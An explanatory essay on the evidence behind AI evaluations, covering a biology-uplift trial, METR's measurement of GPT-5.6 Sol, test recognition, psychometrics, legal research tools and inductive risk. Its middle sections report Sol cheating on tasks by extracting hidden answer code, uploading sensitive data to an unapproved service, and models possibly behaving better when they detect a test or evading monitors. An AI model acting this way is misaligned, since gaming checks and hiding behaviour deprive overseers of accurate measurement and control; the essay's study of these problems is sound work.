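Language models now beat experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, which has raised the worry that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices do biology in a real laboratory.

In one trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks.

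Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). This result would surprise anyone who had used the benchmark scores to predict what novices would achieve. It is also evidence that mid-2025 models had not made such work easy for beginners.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group would finish. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed even a large effect. If the models had doubled people's odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

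Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent, just short of statistical significance), and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 per cent of novices would manage a task without a language model, about 14 per cent would with one, but anything from 7 to 26 per cent is plausible.

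The trial also measured how much help these novices got from the models, which may be well below what the models could provide. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks written by experts overstate the help beginners get, partly because experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. By the same reasoning, the trial provides little evidence about how much the models would help a trained biologist or an organised group.

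The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain the materials or join the stages into one project. An evaluator can't estimate the actual danger simply by scaling the result up or down.

The trial also does not cover later models. The newest ones it included were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, and say that policy should rest on repeated testing. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes between evidence that supports a claim, defeats it or leaves it unresolved. In these terms, the trial comes close to defeating the claim that mid-2025 models greatly helped novices working alone, but it leaves unresolved whether current models are safe in this respect.

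### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same way.

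The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figures differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. Only the 30 per cent rate puts the model's horizon below the length of those tasks.

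Each treatment also assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Discarding them assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, which is doubtful when the discarded ones include several of the most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

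METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

The time horizon cannot have been the main support for that judgement. METR also cites benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, from which it inferred that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The judgement follows if those models can't fully automate AI research either, which METR seems to take as given.

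This argument is reasonable and resembles how climate scientists rely on background knowledge when they can't test a projection. The claim is also fairly modest, since a model could be much better than its predecessors and still be far from replacing a whole research staff. But the evidence is weaker than a direct measurement would have been. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was judging, and METR's summary doesn't list them. A trend is also unreliable for predicting a model that departs from it, and AISI reports that two closed models in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed.

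METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It adds that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

A company can decide whether to restrict Sol's access to its network without knowing whether the model's time horizon is 11 hours or 270. Sol's cheating already shows that it can find and exploit flaws in the software around it, and that it sometimes does so even when the task forbids it.

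### When a model recognises a test

METR focused on capability because it considers this the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It expects propensity, meaning how models tend to behave, to matter more as capabilities grow. Propensity is harder to test because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families.

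Elicitation also affects this measurement. Different models responded best to different questions, and using a fixed set understated the ability by up to 0.08. Sessions generated by Claude models generally looked more like real use, whichever model was judging, and Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

Asking models whether they are being tested measures their ability to detect a test. The evidence is patchier on their propensity to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this evidence. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Working together, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that covert misbehaviour became more common when they suppressed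 a model's reasoning about its situation, and rarer when they introduced the idea of a test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues work out what this does to different kinds of safety claim. "The model can do this" survives, because the model did it. "The model does this 5 per cent of the time" becomes doubtful outside the test. "The model does this less than 10 per cent of the time in real use" may turn out to be false even though the test result seemed to confirm it. They define the evaluation differential as

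ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and P_D is the rate in conditions like real use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and the limit is 10 per cent. If other evidence suggests that testing lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20, and the rate in use is

P_D = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25.

The model passes the test comfortably and breaks the limit in use.

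More testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal whether a model behaves differently in real use, because it only gives a more precise value for P_T, the rate measured in tests. Including real-use conditions doesn't help either if the evaluator reports only the overall average. With equal numbers of test and real-use cases, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in real use gets the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

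Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. Evaluators often make tests harsh, too. If they have good evidence that a test makes the bad behaviour more likely than ordinary use does, a low rate in the test is reassuring. A test that the model recognises can therefore still provide reassurance, but the evaluator has to establish whether recognition makes the bad behaviour more or less likely.

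*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because mentions of being tested appeared so often in the model's output that the results seemed unreliable.

### Asking a model what it is like

An easier way to study propensity is to give a model a psychological questionnaire. The model might rate how far it agrees with statements such as "women are too easily offended", and researchers would treat its total score as a measure of sexism. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether such scores predict behaviour. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and then set them everyday tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and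 gave advice on moral dilemmas.

The questionnaires passed one of the usual checks, in that models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as theory predicts and studies of people have found. But the scores were poor predictors of what the models did in the tasks. Their correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism, so models with lower scores on those two tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women full of words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt a candidate's chances.

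Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about a sensitive topic triggers the model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This only requires the model to respond differently to questions about sexism than to tasks where sexism might show, not to recognise that it is being tested. The finding also raises a concern about construct validity, because scores can correlate with each other as expected and still fail to predict behaviour.

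The study is limited because it compares each questionnaire with only one task and tests mostly fairly small open models. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that researchers in this line of work often haven't shown that the comparison tasks measure the intended trait either. For example, word choice in reference letters may be a poor measure of sexism.

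*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests whether questionnaires made for people are the wrong instrument for language models. It reports that the gap between self-report and behaviour remained with questions written specially for the models. Their descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour only for wordiness. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated fairly well with ratings by other language models (0.53) but poorly with ratings by people (0.18), so an evaluator who used only AI judges would have thought the questionnaire worked.

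*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Under some conditions, such as when the model answered in the same session as the task, questions about a specific behaviour predicted it considerably better than broad personality tests did. But a safety evaluator usually wants to predict behaviour in later sessions with other users. The paper warns that replacing behavioural tests with such questions could produce misleading safety certificates.

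### Better evidence about ordinary behaviour

One response is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI put models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. When AISI's test software ran ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely do better than chance at telling the records from those of real use. But when AISI asked two of the models about the sabotage scenarios, they could tell them from real use. The tests were therefore less realistic in the scenarios where realism mattered most, perhaps because a situation that might lead a model to do serious harm is itself unusual.

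To avoid invented scenarios, OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation, in which researchers take real conversations between users and an earlier model and have the new model respond instead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 0.25 per cent of real coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees, Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

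This comes close to a direct test, and the result is useful to the payroll company. At a rate of one case in 400, a team that gives the agent 20 tasks a day should expect about one such action every 20 working days. However, OpenAI's employees may give an agent different work from the payroll company's, and the method can only find dangers that resemble something in past conversations.

Monitoring after release catches some of what testers miss. Weidinger and colleagues compare it with medicine, where doctors and patients report side effects that trials were unlikely to find. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities then issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. But monitoring finds a harm only after it has begun, so it is a poor main safeguard when the first failure could be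 catastrophic. It also works badly for open-weight models, because people can run them on private systems.

The number of incidents that monitors report is hard to interpret, because

incidents observed = incidents that happen × share that monitors detect.

Twenty observed incidents could mean that 25 occurred and 80 per cent were detected, or that 200 occurred and 10 per cent were detected. METR reasons similarly about Sol. It was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it might become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to evade detection.

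A fall in visible faults could still reassure METR if there were separate evidence that detection hadn't become worse, for instance if monitors still caught faults that researchers had planted. Without such evidence, the fall could mean fewer faults or worse detection. Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did is ambiguous in the same way. As Transformer explains, Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them and not say so.

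Researchers can try to resolve this by studying a model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes simple statistical classifiers that read a model's internal activity. These classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones fairly well in all six models studied, whatever the models wrote. This shows that the difference is present inside the models, but not that it affects their behaviour. To test that, researchers have to change the internal activity and check whether behaviour changes too. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which doing so shifted safety-relevant behaviour.

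Outside evaluators rarely have the access to do this with a leading closed model. METR says a traditional test before release can't establish whether training has made a model behave better or just made it better at evading its monitors. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes that developers work with METR to analyse incidents inside their own companies and check whether their training might be suppressing evidence of something worse.

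## Joining separate studies into one argument: a worked example

People who have to approve a new use often have several studies, none of which covers the whole use. The payroll company might have the developer's benchmark score and another firm's finding that its engineers catch nine in ten faults in AI-written code. It is tempting to combine them into a forecast of how many faulty repairs will reach the payroll. In his July 2026 paper, Reynolds argues that this can go wrong even when both studies are sound:

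Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Here C₁ and C₂ are inferences, and Warr means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for the intended use. C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference, C₁ followed by C₂. The formula means that good enough evidence for each inference does not guarantee good enough evidence for the combination.

### Checking that two studies meet

Reynolds proposes an audit of the joins between studies. The evaluator describes both ends of each inference by five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. She then checks that the first inference ends where the second begins. His main example is a law firm that wants to use an AI research assistant because its underlying model did well on a legal benchmark:

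| Field | Developer's benchmark | Law firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A language model | The model, a legal database, a drafting template and a reviewing lawyer |
| Population | Questions written to the benchmark's rules | Two kinds of research request that the firm receives |
| Conditions | The question comes with the legal texts it needs | The assistant has to search for the texts |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
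| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns are about "legal tasks", but they differ in every field. Each difference requires either evidence that it does not weaken the argument or a further study that connects the two sides.

Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of the benchmark's questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in the assistant's drafts. The assistant could still miss a decisive case on one request in five, leaving those final memos seriously defective, because the benchmark did not test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in the drafts.

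### Legal research tools that cite real cases

Companies that sell legal research tools have made a similar leap in their advertising, inferring the quality of the answers from the way the tools work. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in its Westlaw database.

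Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no published evidence for these claims, so they tested the tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on about a third. Searching a database helped, since GPT-4 without one did worse. But Lexis+ AI, the best of the tools, gave accurate and properly supported answers to only 65 per cent of the questions, and Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent.

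Many of the errors were hard to spot. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that a different judge had decided. A lawyer who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to find them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that a cited source must both exist and support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date.

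Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose challenging questions, and they say their figures are not an unbiased estimate of how often the tools hallucinate in everyday legal work. The products have also changed since 2024. Newer studies do not simply update the figures, because each differs from the original in at least one of the five fields.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested survey tools from the same two companies on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's tool was right 58 per cent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 per cent. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50 per cent. The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who had missed some of the laws. Correcting the key raised the score of STARA, a tool some of the researchers had helped to develop, from 83 to 92 per cent.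 The researchers checked the key only where STARA disagreed with it, so the commercial tools' true scores may also be somewhat higher.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports a more favourable result from comparing four products with lawyers who worked without generative AI. On 200 research questions in July 2025, the products scored 74 to 78 per cent on a mix of accuracy, sources and presentation, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent. But the market leaders were absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participating vendor is a Vals AI customer. The study is evidence that some AI tools can do well on such questions, but not that Westlaw's or LexisNexis's tools have improved.

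Errors still reach the courts. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief cannot show how common such errors are.

Changing even one component of a system can make an earlier result misleading. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four language models and tested them on the EU's data protection law and a French-language civil code. The share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 8 to 48 per cent. For data protection questions, GPT-5 hallucinated less often than GPT-4 with one search method (20 against 31 per cent of answers) but more often with the other (36 against 20), so testing only the first method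 would have led to the wrong choice of model for the second.

The choice of outcome matters here too. When Das and colleagues counted only claims that the reference material contradicted, leaving out those it failed to support, GPT-5 did better with both search methods. This comparison is tentative because, for half of the systems, the narrower count gave a higher rate on the civil code than the broader one, which could not happen if both counts used the same labels. They also found that questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than questions typical of citizens, which matters for the housing charity's two uses.

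### When better systems make less visible errors

Two studies can match in all five fields and still give a wrong forecast together. Suppose one study relates several systems' benchmark scores to the defects in their drafts, and another measures how many of those defects lawyers catch. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* the state of a draft (defective or sound), and *Z* the event that the final memo is defective. Reynolds gives the correct way to combine them:

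P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*).

The left side is the probability that a final memo is defective, given the system's benchmark score. On the right, *d* stands for each possible state of the draft in turn. P(*D* = *d* | *B*) is the probability that a system with that score produces a draft in that state. P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) is the probability that the final memo is defective after review, given the draft's state and the system's score. Σ means adding the products for the two states.

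But the second study gives only P(*Z* | *D* = *d*), an average over all the systems. Using this average in the formula is safe if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score doesn't further help predict whether review will succeed. That condition fails if better systems make errors that are harder to see. For example, weak systems might mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can catch, while strong ones mostly leave out an important case.

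With some invented numbers for 100 drafts from each of two systems, and assuming that review adds no new defects, the forecast could go wrong like this:

| | Lower-scoring system | Higher-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 40 | 10 |
| Defective drafts that reviewers fix | 39 | 6 |
| Defective final memos | 1 | 4 |
| Forecast from the average rate | 4 | 1 |

Reviewers fix 45 of the 50 defective drafts across both systems, or 90 per cent. Applying that average to each system predicts four defective memos from the lower-scoring system and one from the higher-scoring system, but the actual numbers are one and four. In the formula, the higher-scoring system's probability should be 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, but using the average gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

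One might object that "defective" was too crude a description of the drafts. If the studies had recorded invented citations and missing cases separately, the outcome field would have shown the mismatch. Reynolds agrees, and regards the finer description as a way to repair the argument. But an evaluator can make that repair only if the original researchers recorded the type of defect and she suspects that it matters. Filling in the five fields doesn't guarantee either condition.

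### Chains, agreement and replacement

Studies can also support a decision without forming a chain. In a chain, which Reynolds calls composition, the conclusion of one study is a premise of the next. For example, one study might find that benchmark scores predict defects in drafts, and the next that those defects predict defects in final memos.

In convergence, several studies provide evidence about the same claim without relying on each other's results. A benchmark and an expert's assessment might each suggest that a model reasons well about law. Their agreement strengthens that claim, but by less if the expert used the benchmark's questions. The agreement doesn't show how many defects will remain in the firm's memos.

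Replacement means that a study of the target use makes the earlier inference unnecessary, as when the housing charity tests a model on its own tenants' questions. If the law firm samples its own requests and checks the final memos, citing that study as confirmation of the benchmark would be a mistake, because the firm would have had the same evidence without the benchmark.

### The law firm's test

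Reynolds works through such a local study in detail, using invented data. An employment-law group in Ontario wants the assistant to search its database and draft one-page memos, which a lawyer will check line by line. The study covers two kinds of request: whether a contract's termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed worker should reasonably have received.

The firm develops its prompts and scoring rules on old files, then freezes the whole system and tests it on later files, with 200 requests of each kind. Before the assistant produces anything, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite, so that the firm doesn't grade the assistant only on the sources the assistant found. The lawyers also record where they disagreed, which is sensible given the gaps in the Department of Labor's answer key.

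The assistant drafts two memos for each request, one using its ordinary search results and one after the testers add similar-looking but legally irrelevant cases near the top of the results. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and scorers assess each draft before and after review without knowing which version they have.

A memo has a substantive defect if it omits a required authority, cites a passage that does not support the claim, or contains an unresolvable citation, meaning one that leads to no source. The firm tolerates a defect rate of up to 3 per cent in the final memos but allows no unresolvable citations. It calls a use "supported" if the 95 per cent upper bound on the defect rate is below 3 per cent and no unresolvable citation remains. It calls the use "defeated" if the lower bound is above 3 per cent or an unresolvable citation remains, and "unresolved" in all other cases.

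| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Unresolvable citations left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 3 | Defeated |

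It may seem odd that one defect passes and two do not, since both are well under 3 per cent of 200 memos, which would be six. But a small number of defects can be luck. If the true rate were exactly 3 per cent, the chance of seeing at most one defect would be

0.97²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 per cent. The chance of seeing at most two would be about 5.9 per cent, slightly more than the 5 per cent that the firm's rule allows. The upper bounds are 2.35 per cent for one defect and 3.11 per cent for two. The firm therefore does not know whether the assistant can cope with irrelevant cases in termination-clause requests. It can test more requests of that sort, but it can't add the ordinary memos to the sample to make the bound smaller.

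The reasonable-notice results leave little doubt, with defect rates of 9 and 12 per cent and lower bounds of 5.90 and 8.41 per cent. Even with fewer defects, the unresolvable citations would have ruled out both uses.

The firm could not have told from the drafts alone how different the two kinds of request were. With ordinary search results, 19 per cent of the termination-clause drafts and 26 per cent of the reasonable-notice drafts were defective. The difference was much larger in the review. If the lawyers introduced no new defects, they fixed 37 of the 38 defective termination-clause drafts but only 34 of the 52 defective notice drafts. Applying the termination-clause rate to the notice drafts would have predicted one or two defective memos instead of 18.

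These bounds treat the memos as independent, but in a real study the same few lawyers would review many memos. Reynolds says the analysis should allow for this. The supported result also applies only to this version of the assistant, used with this database and review procedure, so it would not justify skipping the review.

### Why the result does not validate the benchmark

The termination-clause result doesn't prove that the developer's benchmark predicts success in legal practice, because the firm tested only one system, which has only one benchmark score. That score is the same for requests that went well and requests that went badly, so it can't explain the difference. The 400 requests therefore provide only one data point on how benchmark scores relate to success in practice.

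To test the benchmark, someone would have to run several distinct systems on the same requests and see whether those with higher scores left fewer defects. Different versions of one product would be less informative, because they may share strengths and weaknesses unrelated to the score. The firm can still use the benchmark to choose which systems to try.

### Stable averages and changing answers

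Sometimes evidence is missing because a developer has published only an average. If a model's benchmark score stays at 92 per cent after an update, the model may still have become worse at the questions the firm asks every day, with the decline offset by gains on questions it never asks.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, showed how large such hidden changes can be. They put about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The added text had nothing to do with the questions, so a reliable model should have answered as before. They took 20 answers to each question with the extra text and 20 without, and compared two measures:

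average change = (1/*N*) × Σ *δᵢ*,

instability = (1/*N*) × Σ |*δᵢ*|.

*N* is the number of questions, and *δᵢ* is the change in the model's success rate on question *i*. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a change counts, not its direction. If the success rate rises by 20 points on one of two questions and falls by 20 on the other, the average change is zero but the instability is 20 points.

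Mistral Large 3's average on the factual benchmark SimpleQA fell by only 1.8 points, but its instability was 9.6 points. Its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 51.6 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with an average that moved by at most 0.9 points on each of the four benchmarks, though its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of questions still fell by up to 12.2 points. These figures allow for the random variation that would appear even if the extra text had no effect.

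The made-up words are artificial, but Zhang and colleagues also found instability in GPT-5.4 when they used random web pages and unrelated earlier questions. They ran the models with little or no reasoning before the answer, and more reasoning partly reduced the problem. The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on one benchmark, so a firm can't identify its risky requests from the questions that were affected in another model.

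Instability is also limited, because it measures only change. Reynolds describes a set of 100 items in which ten are very likely to go seriously wrong both before and after an alteration. The average change and the instability are both zero, as they would be for a set with no serious failures. A law firm needs to know how many defects remain as well as whether the number has changed.

Developers can help by keeping results for individual questions, along with the prompts, tools and model version. If the questions are confidential, they can give an independent auditor access. The firm could then check whether the model failed on questions like its own, and test those more heavily.

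### Is the audit worth doing?

One objection is that the audit adds nothing to Kane's account of validity. Reynolds concedes that Kane's account can include assumptions about how studies fit together. But he replies that Kane's advice to look for the weakest link assumes the links form a chain, and that this assumption is easy to overlook when a developer produces one study, a law firm produces another, and a third party combines them.

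That is a good reason to use the audit, but it makes the audit a practical aid rather than a new theory of validity. Its value therefore depends on whether evaluators who use it catch more mistakes than those who do not. Reynolds acknowledges that nobody has tested this and proposes comparing evaluators' decisions with and without an explicit audit.

A more practical worry is that ordinary organisations can't afford Reynolds's design. Few law firms could have lawyers prepare answers to 400 requests and review 800 drafts. Reynolds replies that the design shows what a broad, precise approval would take, and that a smaller firm can do less if it also claims less. Such a firm could check the assistant on a modest number of closed files, run it alongside normal work without using its memos, and log its errors. The firm would then approve a narrower use and state which risks it had not measured,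 such as rare failures and missed authorities.

The firm doesn't have to start again when the model is updated either. It has to test the new model's output, but it can often reuse its request categories, lists of authorities and scoring rules. Filling in the five fields is mostly clerical, and software could help. Working out which differences between the studies might matter costs more, because it requires people who know the work. In the invented case, it took a lawyer to suspect that irrelevant cases near the top of the search results might mislead the assistant.

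## How much evidence is enough, and what approval should cover

The law firm in Reynolds's example tolerated defects in up to 3 per cent of its final memos. The firm could not have worked out that limit by studying the memos, because the right limit depends on how much harm a defective memo does and how much work the assistant saves. Even with a limit, the firm could not be certain that the assistant met it. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when someone accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

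### Why the cost of a mistake matters

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should require much more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed it to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

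Rudner argued that values enter science at the step from evidence to conclusion. This makes his argument harder to dismiss than earlier ones, such as the argument that values affect science because scientists choose which problems to study. Critics could answer that those choices come before the research. Rudner's argument applies directly to models, since "this model is adequate for this use" is a hypothesis that no finite test can prove.

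Heather Douglas (2000) applied the argument to studies of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. Lusk and Elliott (2022) describe her case in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*. Researchers who compare cancer rates in animals with and without exposure to dioxins have to choose a level of statistical significance. A strict level gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. If regulators use the results, missed effects lead to too little regulation, which damages people's health, while false alarms lead to too much, which costs industry money. Douglas holds that the choice should depend on how one values these outcomes. She also found that values matter earlier, when researchers decide how to classify ambiguous evidence.

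AI evaluators also make early choices of this kind, as METR did when it decided how to score the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

### Could evaluators just report a probability?

Richard Jeffrey thought Rudner had misunderstood the scientist's job. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he suggested that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. Whoever has to act can then combine the probability with how bad each possible mistake would be.

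His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample find no active virus, so the whole batch is probably safe. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. If a scientist has to accept or reject "this batch is free from active virus" once for everybody, her verdict will be wrong for one of them. The problem is worse for a scientific law, because people use it in many decisions where mistakes have very different consequences.

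Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so she has made a value judgement after all. This is not very convincing as it stands, because a person can be 90 per cent confident of rain without first accepting a separate claim about her confidence. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics who fault Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. An evaluator's private confidence may range from 0.85 to 0.95, but if her client needs one figure, she has to choose it knowing that the client will act on it.

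The probability also depends on the evaluator's earlier scoring choices. If she reached 0.9 by counting half-right answers as correct, the client can't adjust for that without knowing about it. So Jeffrey's division of labour works only in part. The housing charity knows better than any benchmark developer how much losing a home harms a tenant, and it should decide for itself how much weight to give that harm. But it needs the evaluator's main scoring choices along with her probability, and ideally the results under other choices, as METR gave for Sol.

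Jeffrey was right that the vaccine hypothesis leaves out what the vaccine is for. Lusk and Elliott solve this by putting the purpose into the hypothesis, extending Parker's approach from models to scientific claims in general. Suppose a factory has tested a sample of buckles and found no defects. One hypothesis is that relying on this result when making trouser belts will very probably produce belts that keep trousers up. Another is that relying on it when making seat belts will very probably produce belts that hold an adult in a crash. Someone can accept the first hypothesis and reject the second without seeming to contradict herself.

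Rudner might have replied that a scientist should consider every possible use before accepting the plain hypothesis. Lusk and Elliott object that nobody else could then tell which uses she had considered, or whether her verdict still held when circumstances changed.

### A rule for relying on a model

Jeffrey also sets out what he calls the Bayes criterion, a standard way to combine probabilities with losses by choosing the action with the best expected result. To apply it to a model, let *p* be the probability that the model is adequate for the stated use, *C* the loss from relying on an inadequate model, and *M* the loss from rejecting an adequate one.

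| | Model is adequate | Model is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on it | 0 | *C* |
| Reject it | *M* | 0 |

The expected cost of relying on the model is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of rejecting it is *p* × *M*. Relying on it is the better choice if

(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *M*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

Suppose *p* is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 0.5 and the rule permits the use. If *C* is 50 and *M* is 1, the bar is 50/51, or about 0.98, and the rule forbids it, because relying on the model has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5, while rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

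Only the relative severity of the two mistakes matters. A probability of 0.9 means odds of nine to one, so relying on the model makes sense as long as wrongly relying on it is less than nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. People who can't measure how bad either mistake would be may still be able to judge whether one is nine times as bad as the other.

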